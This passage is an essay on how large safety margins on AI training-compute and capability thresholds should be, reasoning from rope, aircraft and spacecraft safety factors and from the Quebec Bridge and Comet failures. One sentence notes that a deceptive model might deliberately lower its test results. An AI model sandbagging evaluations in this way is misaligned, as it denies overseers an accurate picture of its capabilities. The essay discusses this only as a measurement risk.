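# How Large Safety Margins on AI Compute and Capability Thresholds Should Be

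## What a safety margin is and what AI thresholds do

A safety margin is the distance between the level allowed in use and the level at which harm begins. Engineers build such margins into ropes, bridges and aircraft, and toxicologists apply them to food. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have set comparable limits on artificial intelligence. Some apply to the computation used to train a model, and others to what the model can do in tests. Each limit implies a safety margin, even if nobody has stated its size.

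### Safety factors

A rope that breaks under a load of 500 kg and is rated for 100 kg has a safety factor of 5, which is the load at which it fails divided by the load allowed in use. The margin is the distance between the two loads, which can be stated as a difference (400 kg) or as a ratio (fivefold). *Safe Design* (Hansson 2006) uses the term "safety margin" only for differences, such as the minimum spacing between aircraft in flight. Amounts of computation span many powers of ten, so a ratio is more useful for them.

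A margin also needs a baseline, an estimate to measure it from. For the rope this is the 500 kg, which comes from a test. *Recommended Safety Practices for Use of Fiber Rope* (Cordage Institute, 2019) defines minimum breaking strength as the force that a new rope must withstand in a laboratory. The user divides that figure by a factor to get the working limit. The institute recommends a factor between 5 and 12 for general use, and advises a higher one if a failure could kill someone, if the rope has knots in it, or if the loads are not accurately known. The baseline can also be the expected load. With a load of 3 tons and a factor of 10, the user needs a rope that breaks at 30 tons. *Lifting slings and winch lines* (NSW Government) gives the same formula and warns that it does not account for shock loads.

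Hansson lists five things that engineers use safety factors to guard against: loads higher than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the thing fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Statistics can describe how loads and materials vary, at least near the middle of the range, but data on the extremes are usually too thin. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in its use, and Hansson doubts that a calculation can correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. Part of any safety factor is therefore an allowance for ignorance that nobody can put a probability on, which helps explain why a factor might be 5 rather than 1.1.

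Food toxicology resembles the AI problem more closely than rope does, because toxicologists do not test on people to find the dose at which harm begins. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* traces the standard method to Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration. In 1954 they proposed dividing a dose that did no harm to laboratory animals by 100. Toxicologists now usually explain the 100 as a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and humans, times another 10 for the differences among humans. They use factors as high as 5,000 for substances that may have severe effects.

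### Training compute and the ratio D/T

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform in training a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centers, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its full speed of 312 trillion operations per second. About 53,000 of these chips would need to run at full speed for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the compute by ten, or one order of magnitude, and the computing cost rises in proportion. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing cost in 2024 was about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about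 $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run.

Regulators care about this number because it roughly predicts what a model will be able to do. Researchers have found that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts, falls in a regular way as training compute increases. These relationships are known as scaling laws. Capabilities improve less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until the score jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking. That may be right, but the jump still matters where only a fully correct answer is useful.

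Suppose a dangerous capability first appears at training compute D, and a law or treaty sets a threshold at T. The safety margin is then D/T. If D is 10^26 and T is 10^24, the margin is 100, or two orders of magnitude. *Safety Factors and Exposure Limits* (Hansson, 2010) gives a definition that applies here almost unchanged, which is the largest burden "not believed to cause damage" divided by the highest burden allowed. The difficulty is that this relies on a belief about where damage begins, and that belief may be wrong.

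Rope makers learn a rope's breaking strength by breaking samples. Finding D the same way would require training the very model that a prohibition exists to prevent, and testers could not simply discard it afterward. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, it is prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy is gone. Tests of existing models can provide a lower bound on D. If thorough tests of models at 10^25 FLOP reveal no dangerous capability, D is above 10^25 FLOP for the methods then in use, but the tests don't show how far above.

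The wide spread among treaty proposals suggests how little anyone knows about D. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists limits of 10^21 FLOP (from Miotti and Wasil), 10^23 (Bilge), 10^24 (Trager and others) and 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). If D were 10^26, these limits would have margins of 100,000, 1,000, 100 and 10. If D were 10^24, the PauseAI limit would have a margin of one tenth, so it would permit dangerous models.

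D is also not quite a single number, because developers improve a model after the main training run with further training, better prompts and tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They want regulators to set T by what the finished system can do, and suggest that regulators could add a buffer of about an order of magnitude for later improvements.

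### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A developer can work out a model's training compute before the run begins, from the model's design and the amount of training data. A compute threshold can therefore impose conditions on a run, or forbid it, before the model exists. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Testers can apply it only once the model is at least partly trained.

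Capability is much closer than compute to what people fear. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The forum reports that AI companies use capability thresholds more than any other kind in their safety policies. But capability is hard to measure. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result a great deal, and it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. There is also an elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools or further training. A developer or a deceptive model might also deliberately lower the result.

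The companies' thresholds also differ from one another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that Google DeepMind defines its cyberattack threshold by the expected additional harm, while OpenAI defines its own by what the model can do. The same model could cross OpenAI's "High" level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold. Outsiders often cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the companies rely on internal tests.

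Risk thresholds are the most direct kind because they limit the likelihood and severity of harm itself. American aviation regulators, for instance, want failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds ideal in principle, but think estimates of AI risk are far too unreliable to decide anything alone. They also note that a hard risk limit would give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using that to help choose capability thresholds, and making decisions mainly by those capability thresholds. Compute is used to identify the models worth testing.

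Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. A safety margin on compute has to allow for the uncertainty in all three. Laboratories have recently begun to discuss limits on loss itself, which is one step closer to risk. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* to contribute to that discussion.

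### Filters and prohibitions

What happens to a developer who crosses a threshold matters as much as where the threshold is set. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, and assess and reduce the risks, but may try to show that the presumption is mistaken. Crossing this threshold triggers further scrutiny of the model, which a threshold that prohibits models outright does not allow.

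Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds depends on this difference. They concede that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but it is easy to calculate, developers know it in advance, and outsiders can verify it without seeing trade secrets. With given methods, a developer also cannot reduce it without making the model weaker. Heim and Koessler argue that such a measure should trigger only light, provisional requirements, and that burdensome, final ones should wait for a better measure. Compute should therefore serve as an initial filter that separates the few models that deserve attention from the many that almost certainly do not. Capability tests then determine which safeguards those few need. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, such as tight security around the model, provided that the developer can drop them if the tests raise no concerns.

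A filter can therefore have a large margin. Every model between T and D is a false alarm. Under a filter, a false alarm leads to a notification and a round of tests, after which the developer carries on, whereas under a prohibition the model is lost, along with whatever good it would have done. Widening the margin from 10 to 1,000 adds harmless training runs across two more orders of magnitude of compute to the false alarms in either case, but only the prohibition stops those runs. Heim and Koessler give the corresponding rule that the stricter the requirements, the higher the threshold should be.

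Heim and Koessler say, however, that a threshold below the level of the leading models would create a large "margin of safety" but burden companies whose models later prove harmless. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a similar complaint about a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP, which he put about 100 times below the leading models. He said it could impose costs on smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The objection has some merit, but it is much weaker at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^23. On Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs around $70,000, and a serious round of safety tests might well cost more than that.

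The drawbacks of a prohibition are clear from the start. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training above 10^24 FLOP. They estimate that two models already in use, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times that much. They admit that the agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities, but accept this because nobody knows where D is and because they consider a limit set too high far worse than one set too low. Their draft also includes a less restrictive tier, in which runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring. If D were 10^26, the ban would have a margin of 100 and the monitoring a margin of 10,000. An earlier proposal, *Taking control* (2023), also has two tiers, with regulation above a lower "danger threshold" and a moratorium above a higher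 one.

Not everyone accepts compute even as a filter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the computer scientist Sara Hooker's view that the relationship between compute and risk is poorly understood and changing fast, so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail". Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what these thresholds are for. Their reply works for filters that wrongly catch a model, because later tests can clear it. It doesn't work for bans, or for dangerous models that fall below a filter's threshold. Choosing the size of the margin is therefore hard mainly for prohibitions, where blocking a safe model and allowing a dangerous one are both serious mistakes.

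### How margins fail

A rope with a safety factor of 5 can still break at its rated load, for example because the baseline was wrong. The 500 kg figure is for a new rope in a laboratory, and a rope on a crane that is knotted and full of grit may be much weaker. The same error occurs in AI if people infer D from tests that failed to bring out what the models could do.

The baseline can also move. Rope weakens with wear, and D falls with algorithmic progress, as researchers find ways to get the same capability from less computation. Barnett points out that a training limit works only while the models people can train under it are harmless, and that governments must lower the limit once they aren't. If D fell tenfold a year, for example, a margin of 100 would last two years.

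People can also use up a safety margin. Hansson mentions drivers who, given better brakes, drove faster or braked later. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four comparable options that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for a developer under a compute limit: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model already trained, and spending far more computation when the model runs. The paper suggests that, with the last option, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. A developer who did this would use up a margin of 100 without breaking any rule. This problem is not much helped by better measurement, which addresses a wrong baseline, or by regular revision, which addresses a moving one. A stricter limit may make the workaround more attractive.

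## The 1.5 safety factor in aircraft structures

An airliner's structure has a safety factor of 1.5, compared with the 5 to 12 that the Cordage Institute recommends for rope. This means a wing only has to withstand 1.5 times the worst load its designers expect. Wings still very rarely break in flight, mostly because engineers have good estimates of both the load and the strength. No one can yet claim estimates that good for a limit on AI.

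### Limit load and ultimate load

Limit load is the largest load that designers expect an aircraft to meet in service, for example in a violent gust or a sharp pull-up. Ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by the safety factor. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS 25.301 Loads* requires a structure to carry its limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and its ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. The factor is 1.5 unless a rule specifies another value. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) has the same factor in almost the same words.

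A wing may bend permanently between the two loads, but it must not break. This range exists for accidents, and pilots are not supposed to use it. An aircraft that has been in it may need repairs before it flies again.

Engineers estimate the limit load, which is the highest load a wing is expected to meet in service. They multiply it by 1.5 and design the wing to withstand the result. A regulator setting a compute limit must instead guess D, the compute at which a dangerous capability first appears, and divide it by a safety factor. Unlike engineers, who can strengthen a wing that turns out too weak, the regulator can't raise D.

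### Where the number came from

In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine to hold about five times his weight. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history for the US Air Force, quotes the letter and traces the factor's decline to 1.5. In the 1920s American designers worked with load factors, which are multiples of the aircraft's weight. They set a load factor that each type of aircraft had to withstand without failing, and assumed that pilots would rarely exceed half of it. This amounted to a safety factor of 2, though it was based on little flight data.

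Test pilots soon went well past half the design load factor. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled up sharply in a pursuit plane designed for a load factor of 8.5 and reached 7.8, which left a safety factor of about 1.1. The Army raised the design load factor for pursuit planes to 12. By 1930 pilots had reached 9 in one of those planes, the PW-9, which left a safety factor of 1.33.

Two reports drew opposite conclusions from the same PW-9 test measurements, in which loads on the tail reached about two-thirds of the design load. The first report assumed a safety factor of 2, under which the tail should have met no more than half the design load, and concluded that design loads were too low. The second assumed a factor of 1.5, under which two-thirds was the expected result, and concluded that the data fit. Muller and Schmid point out that neither assumption had statistical support. Opinion had changed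 because aircraft were regularly flying at two-thirds of their design load without incident.

The Army Air Corps applied the factor of 1.5 to tail loads in 1930 and to the whole structure in March 1934. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps structural specification of 1936, later described the number's origin as "an opinion of what was representative of service flight operations". The Air Corps did not design for the highest load on record because that would have meant an ultimate load factor of 15.75, and it thought the extra weight unjustified. F. R. Shanley, who worked on the civil rules, preferred 1.5 to 2 because it kept the permitted loads high, and he noted that it imposed no penalty on existing aircraft. The move from 2 to 1.5 therefore mostly raised the official limit to the loads that pilots were already reaching, and did not require anyone to build a weaker airplane.

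*The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, a history by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, rejects the popular story that the 1.5 factor came from the properties of the aluminum alloy 24ST. That alloy breaks at about 1.5 times the stress at which it starts to deform permanently, but the Air Corps had adopted 1.5 for tails before it began using 24ST. The same ratio was about 1.7 for 17ST, the common alloy at the time, and ranged from about 1.3 to 1.5 for the steels in use.

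Muller and Schmid conclude that the factor is partly rational, because it reflects real ratios between design loads and flight loads, and partly arbitrary, because nobody can say exactly which variations it protects against. That seems fair, although the evidence is thin. Their account of the number's origin comes almost entirely from the recollections of Epstein and Shanley, and Zipay and colleagues rely on Muller and Schmid.

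### What the 50% is for

Engineers still disagree about what the 1.5 factor covers. Zipay and colleagues say it is meant to cover accidental loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They say it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in materials or faulty manufacture. If the factor saves an aircraft with a misdrilled hole, they call that luck. Yet in 1939 an Air Corps official considered lowering the factor and was persuaded not to, on the grounds that it covered fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in the thickness of material. Hansson also includes human error among the things it covers.

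The two sides disagree partly because Hansson describes what a safety factor can protect against, while Zipay and colleagues describe what an engineer may rely on it for. In practice, the stricter rule helps stop engineers from counting the same 50% margin three times, against a gust, a weak batch of metal and an error in the model. The same mistake would be easy to make with a compute threshold. A factor of ten that allows for better prompting after training can't also allow for a year of algorithmic progress.

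Accidental loads do occur in service. In 1979 a Boeing 727 operating as TWA Flight 841 rolled over and fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds. The crew recovered at around 5,000 feet and landed the badly damaged aircraft, and nobody was killed. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up near Gotemba, Japan, when it met a gust far above the design limit. Zipay and colleagues list seven such break-ups between 1963 and 1991, in what they describe as a partial list.

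### Lower factors for spacecraft

NASA generally uses a minimum safety factor of 1.4 for metal structures. The number dates from around 1960, when an Air Force laboratory studying boosters for the X-20, a planned spaceplane, chose a factor of 1.4 against breaking together with 1.1 against permanent deformation. The laboratory intended the pair only for that booster, but NASA programs adopted the 1.4 and dropped the 1.1.

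NASA used the lower factor to save weight and made up for some of the lost margin by controlling the loads. Shuttle engineers updated the flight software on the day of launch to limit loads during ascent, restricted maneuvers during descent, and compared their models with measurements from flight. Loads still occasionally exceeded the limit. On the first Shuttle flight, a pressure wave from the solid rocket boosters shook the orbiter at a frequency near its natural frequency and buckled a strut. NASA replaced the strut and used water to suppress the wave on later flights.

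In the early 1990s, NASA engineers set out to agree on a common minimum safety factor. Those working on robotic missions settled on 1.4, the same as for crewed missions, because a lower factor would have saved little weight for the added risk. Their 1996 standard is now NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022). Zipay and colleagues estimate that lowering an aircraft's factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4% of its structural weight, and lowering it to 1.25 saves about 10%.

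Missiles, which carry no people, have a safety factor of 1.25, and Muller and Schmid found no clear derivation for it. In the 1950s a committee of the armed services tried to write a joint missile specification. The Air Force favored 1.25, while a Navy draft used 1.5 where people or the launching aircraft were at risk and 1.0 everywhere else. The committee left the number out so that each service could fill in its own. The 1.25 factor first appeared in a published specification in 1959.

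### Breaking wings on purpose

Manufacturers test the factor by bending the wings of a complete airframe on the ground. Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995* reports that the 777's wings broke at 154% of the limit load, about 3% above the required 150%.

The Airbus A380 fell short by about the same amount. In February 2006 its wing broke in a test at 1.45 times the limit load, which is the worst load anyone expected it to meet, according to AviationPros' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006). The requirement was 1.5 times, so the wing had to be changed. Airbus expected to make "refinements at certain points" but not to redesign it. AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* reports that engineers from Airbus and from the European and American regulators would decide what had to change before the aircraft could be certified.

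Later tests reached the target without a reported break. In March 2010 engineers loaded the 787 to 150% of its limit load, which raised the wings by about 25 feet. Boeing (2010) still said it needed further analysis before calling the test a success. The A350 reached 1.5 times its limit load in December 2013. *A350 XWB passes ultimate load wing test* (Fredericks, 2014) reports that the wingtip moved more than five meters and that over 10,000 channels recorded the strains.

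Two wings are a small sample, but both broke within about 3% of the target, which suggests that engineers can predict the strength of an airliner's wing to within a few percent. Manufacturers aim to be this close because a wing that held to 200% of the limit load would carry a lot of unnecessary metal. The tests can't confirm the limit load itself, because the testers choose the load they apply.

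### A formula for the chance of failure

Reliability engineers calculate what a safety factor is worth from the uncertainty in strength and load. Let R be the strength of a structure and S the highest load it will meet. Suppose that both are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that they vary independently. The structure fails if R is less than S, or equivalently if ln R − ln S is negative. That difference also follows a bell curve. Its center is the logarithm of typical strength divided by typical load, and its standard deviation is roughly the square root of V_R² + V_S², where V is relative scatter, the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean. The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the center and the point of failure:

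β = ln(R/S) / √(V_R² + V_S²)

Here R and S stand for the typical (median) values.

With a safety factor of 1.5, a scatter of 5% in strength and a scatter of 15% in load, β is ln(1.5) / √(0.05² + 0.15²) = 0.405 / 0.158, or about 2.6. About 0.5% of a bell curve lies more than 2.6 standard deviations below its center, so the chance of failure is about 1 in 200.

Now suppose the true load is typically 20% above the estimate. The ratio of strength to load drops from 1.5 to 1.25, β drops to about 1.4, and the chance of failure rises to about 8%. An engineer who did not know about the error would still calculate a 0.5% chance of failure.

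| Case | Strength / load | Scatter in strength | Scatter in load | β | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates correct | 1.5 | 5% | 15% | 2.6 | 0.5% |
| True load 20% higher | 1.25 | 5% | 15% | 1.4 | 8% |
| Load twice as variable | 1.5 | 5% | 30% | 1.3 | 9% |
| Strength known exactly | 1.5 | 0% | 15% | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| Factor of 1.4 | 1.4 | 5% | 15% | 2.1 | 1.7% |

Knowing the strength perfectly would help little here, because most of the uncertainty is in the load. If the load were twice as variable, the factor would have to rise from 1.5 to about 2.2 to get back to 0.5%. The same arithmetic applies to a compute limit, where the scatter is far larger.

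Real airliners have a much lower chance of failure than 1 in 200, because their limit load is a rare extreme rather than a typical value. Zipay and colleagues account for this in a simple model, which assumes that loads follow a normal distribution and that every airframe breaks exactly at ultimate load. If the limit load is three standard deviations from the mean, a factor of 1.5 puts the ultimate load at 4.5, and the chance of exceeding it is about 3 in a million. With a factor of 1.4, the chance is about 13 in a million. The two models differ more than a thousandfold on the chance of failure, but in both, going from 1.5 to 1.4 makes failure three or four times as likely. Calculations like these are much better for judging whether a change improves safety than for estimating how safe a structure is.

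### Fixed factors and probabilities

Since the late 1950s, some engineers have wanted to replace the fixed 1.5 safety factor with a target probability of failure. Their main reason was to save weight. If a structure could be shown to meet the target with less metal than the fixed factor requires, it could be built lighter.

Hansson's concern about thin data on extremes applies to the formula above. Engineers often can't tell from tests whether a material's strength follows a lognormal distribution or the similar gamma distribution, and the two can differ enormously in the tails, where failures happen. The 0.5% above depends on such a choice of distribution. Hansson's other concern is that a calculation can't correct for its own errors. He gives the example of a shipbuilder who has a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and an analysis which finds that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion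 for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would install the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis might be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

Reliability engineers reply that a probability can cover this as well. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, holds that a Bayesian approach, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, should in principle handle every uncertainty. In the example above, an engineer might think there is a 1 in 10 chance that the load estimate is 20% too low. The overall chance of failure is then nine-tenths of 0.5% plus one-tenth of 8%, or about 1.3%. This answers Hansson in principle. But well over half of the 1.3% depends on the engineer's guess of 1 in 10, which no test of materials can check, and the calculation leaves out any failure that nobody has thought of. Vrouwenvelder acknowledges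 that engineers in practice still add other protections, such as robust design and quality assurance.

Muller and Schmid worried that a computed reliability would inspire more confidence than it deserved. They also describe how better analysis can remove a margin that nobody knew was there. One study of steel structures found that engineers had long used simplified calculations that called for up to 70% more steel than a rigorous analysis would have, and the extra steel had made the structures safer. The study raised the question of whether structures built to the same rules would still be safe once computers made the rigorous analysis easy.

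Fixed factors can also mislead. No plausible factor makes up for a gross error in design or construction, such as a missing beam. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing about the European building codes, argue that the real risk comes mainly from such errors and that too much attention to the exact factors disguises it.

*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* by Doorn and Hansson treats the two methods as complementary, with probabilities most useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure. That fits the comparison between 1.5 and 1.4, where the models gave similar estimates of the effect of the change but different estimates of the level of risk. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes a safety factor as a method for making decisions from incomplete data, not as a definition of what is right. On that view, 1.5 does not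 have to be the correct number, as long as the rule works in the conditions where people use it.

### Why 1.5 is enough

EASA requires aircraft manufacturers to check their load calculations against measurements in flight, unless they can show that the method is already reliable. Test pilots generally go no higher than about 80% of the limit load, and engineers extrapolate from there. A first use of winglets or a large change in size is a reason for new measurements. If the calculated loads are too low, EASA wants the manufacturer to find out which part of the analysis is wrong rather than multiply everything by a correction factor.

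Aircraft engineers also test a structure's strength, and they test new designs the most. A close relative of an existing aircraft may need only analysis backed by earlier tests, while a new kind of structure normally has to be loaded to its limit and then to its ultimate load. Spacecraft engineers can't test every part, and they have used larger factors for the parts they didn't test: 2.0 for some structures on the International Space Station, 2.6 at NASA's Goddard center, and 3.0 for the Skylab station's launch shroud. These factors are the closest aerospace parallel to a safety margin on AI compute, because nobody can safely test how much compute would be dangerous. Zipay and colleagues reject using a factor of 2.0 as a reason to skip a test, because a high factor doesn't fix a misunderstood load or a brittle part.

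Inspections keep each aircraft in service close to the condition of the one that passed the tests. Loading an airframe once to 150% of its limit load does not show how cracks will grow over thousands of flights, so engineers treat fatigue separately. Such cracks destroyed two Comet airliners in 1954. The US Air Force long used a factor of 4 on fatigue life. It later began to assume that flaws are present from the start, and to design and inspect aircraft so that no flaw grows to a dangerous size. Boeing (1997) put a 777 airframe through the equivalent of 120,000 flights, or 60 years of service.

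Finally, aircraft engineers get better feedback on their designs than builders do. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that the actual stresses in a building are rarely known and that most buildings never collapse, so their real reserves of strength remain unknown. Aircraft fly near their limits often enough, and investigators study crashes closely enough, for engineers to discover errors in the load estimate. This feedback depends on failures being small enough to learn from, which the designers of a limit on catastrophic AI can't count on.

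Even with such feedback, the loads can change faster than the estimates. The American B-47 bomber grew from 125,000 pounds in its first version to 206,700 in a later one. The Air Force also began training its crews below 1,000 feet, where the air is rougher, and refueling the aircraft more often. According to the Air Force handbook on the AFGROW website, the loads on the fleet differed markedly from those its designers had expected, and the Air Force's structural integrity program began with the B-47.

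## The Quebec Bridge, the Comet and Challenger: margins measured from the wrong baseline

The builders of the Quebec Bridge, the makers of the Comet airliner and the managers of the Space Shuttle all believed they had a comfortable safety margin, but they had measured it from the wrong baseline. At Quebec, engineers calculated stresses from a weight estimate that was too low and did not check the estimate as the design became more detailed. The Comet's makers relied on a fatigue test of a cabin section that they had unintentionally made more resistant to fatigue. NASA officials treated damage to a seal as acceptable as long as the seal held, although the design allowed no damage.

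### The weight of the Quebec Bridge

The Quebec Bridge was a railway bridge over the St. Lawrence River, and would have been the largest bridge in the world. On each side of the river, a cantilever arm reached out over the water from a pier, and an anchor arm on the land side balanced it. The two cantilever arms were to hold up a suspended span in the middle. The main load on such a bridge is the weight of its own steel, called the dead load. The southern half collapsed during construction on August 29, 1907. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* reports that 75 workers died and 11 on the span survived.

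Theodore Cooper, a prominent New York engineer, checked and approved the design for the bridge company, and Peter Szlapka drew it up for the contractor, the Phoenix Bridge Company. In 1900 Cooper recommended lengthening the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet. The longer span would put the piers nearer the shore, where ice was less of a danger and construction would be quicker, according to the trade magazine ENR. In recommending it, Cooper assumed he could also allow higher stresses in the steel. Structure magazine reports that he raised the working stress to 21,000 pounds per square inch and lowered the assumed wind load from 56 to 30 pounds per square foot.

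The government's bridge engineer, R. C. Douglas, criticized the high stresses in July 1903. According to the Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908), his superior took Cooper's advice instead, and Douglas had no further authority over the project. The superior then proposed hiring another engineer to check the drawings. Cooper objected that this would make him a subordinate, "which I cannot accept". The government's approval of the drawings became a formality.

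A large bridge's steel must be thick enough to carry the bridge's own weight, which in turn depends on how thick the steel is. Designers therefore assume a weight, size the steel to carry it, calculate what that steel would weigh, and repeat until the assumed and calculated weights agree. For an ordinary bridge, experience usually makes the first guess good enough. The Royal Commission thought the Quebec Bridge needed the repetition because of its size and high stresses, and found that nobody had done it.

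In April 1904 Szlapka told the bridge company that the bridge would weigh no more than about 62.7 million pounds. The total later calculated from the actual weights of the pieces was 74.1 million, 18% more. The specification required the assumed weight to be at least as high as the real one. By early 1905, before workers started to put up the steel, the drawings of the anchor arm were complete enough to give its weight to within about 2%, but nobody calculated it. The commission blamed this partly on pressure of work in the drawing office and partly on Szlapka's confidence in his figures, which Cooper shared.

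Cooper learned of the error in February 1906 from an inspector's report on materials. By then the factory had finished the anchor arm and six sections of it were in place. He estimated that the extra weight raised the stresses by 7 to 10%, judged that this was still safe, and let the work continue.

According to the Royal Commission's history, Szlapka's office calculated stresses for the 1,800-foot design in 1904, but used an estimated weight and did not check that estimate against the finished drawings. Later accounts, including ENR's, tend to differ slightly, saying that the engineers failed to recalculate after lengthening the span.

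### The chords that failed

A 10% error in the stresses should not bring down a bridge with a reasonable safety factor. If the steel could carry twice its permitted stress, for example, the error would have cut the factor from 2 to about 1.8. But the bridge fell when it was half-built, with no train on it, and under stresses well below the maximum its designers expected. The part that failed had a safety factor of less than 1 against the full design load.

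That part was a lower chord, one of the main members that carry compression along the bottom of the bridge. It consisted of four deep, narrow steel ribs joined by a lattice of smaller pieces, which was too weak to make them act as a single column. The Royal Commission blamed the collapse on the design of the chords and said the weight error had hastened it. The commission also considered the weight error serious enough to condemn the bridge even if the chords had been sound. Quebec therefore had two wrong baselines, one for the load and one for the strength.

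Tests might have revealed the weakness. The commission found that Cooper and Szlapka had not made the experiments that such a large structure required, and that the profession did not know enough about steel columns to design the bridge economically. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge Collapse* reports that the contractor secured money for testing, but Cooper turned the offer down for lack of time. After the collapse, engineers loaded one-third-scale copies of the latticed members, which "failed explosively".

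The bridge itself also showed signs of trouble. In June 1907 N. R. McLure, an inspector for the bridge company, reported that some ribs did not line up at four joints. Cooper told him to do the best he could and added, "It is not serious." On August 6 McLure reported bent ribs at another joint. John Deans, the contractor's chief engineer, thought the bend dated from the factory, while Cooper suspected that a beam had struck the chord during construction. McLure replied that he had inspected the chords before they went up and that the bend was new.

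On August 27 McLure and others measured a chord in the anchor arm and found that its bend had grown by more than an inch in about a week. The foreman said he would stop work, then changed his mind overnight. E. A. Hoare, the bridge company's chief engineer, wrote to Cooper that a halt would have a very bad "moral effect" and might end work for the season, because the men would leave.

A. H. Birks, the contractor's engineer on the site, tried to convince himself that the bends had always been there. He doubted the inspectors' measurements because he knew how carefully the designers had worked and could calculate that the stresses were far below the expected maximum. "To engineers the force of such reasoning is very great," the Royal Commission commented. The calculation was wrong, and Birks died in the collapse.

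McLure took the measurements to Cooper in New York. Around noon on August 29, Cooper telegraphed the contractor's office in Pennsylvania to add no more load to the bridge. Deans saw the message at about three o'clock and arranged to discuss it when McLure arrived. The bridge fell at almost the same minute that they met and put off any decision until morning. The commission believed that the bridge was beyond saving after August 27, but that better judgment might have prevented the workers' deaths.

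### The Comet's fatigue test

In May 1952 the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers on a scheduled service. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. To keep passengers comfortable, cabin pressure had to be 8.25 pounds per square inch higher than the pressure outside, about 50% more than the usual difference. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of a court of inquiry into two Comet crashes, calls this working pressure P.

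British rules required a cabin to be strong enough for 2P. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for 2.5P and tested two sections of it at 2P, so its margin on cabin pressure was well above the factor of 1.5 for flight loads. Metal can also fail from fatigue, breaking after many applications of a load it could easily carry once. De Havilland believed that a cabin which survived 2P undamaged would not fail this way from repeated pressurization at P, and the Air Registration Board, the British regulator, agreed.

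By 1953 engineers had begun to question this, and de Havilland carried out a separate fatigue test. Its engineers repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside the front section of the cabin until the metal skin failed at the corner of a window, after 18,000 cycles. At the time, no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurized flights, and the company wanted each aircraft to last for about 10,000. The test therefore seemed to show a margin of more than 20 for the existing fleet and 1.8 for its planned life.

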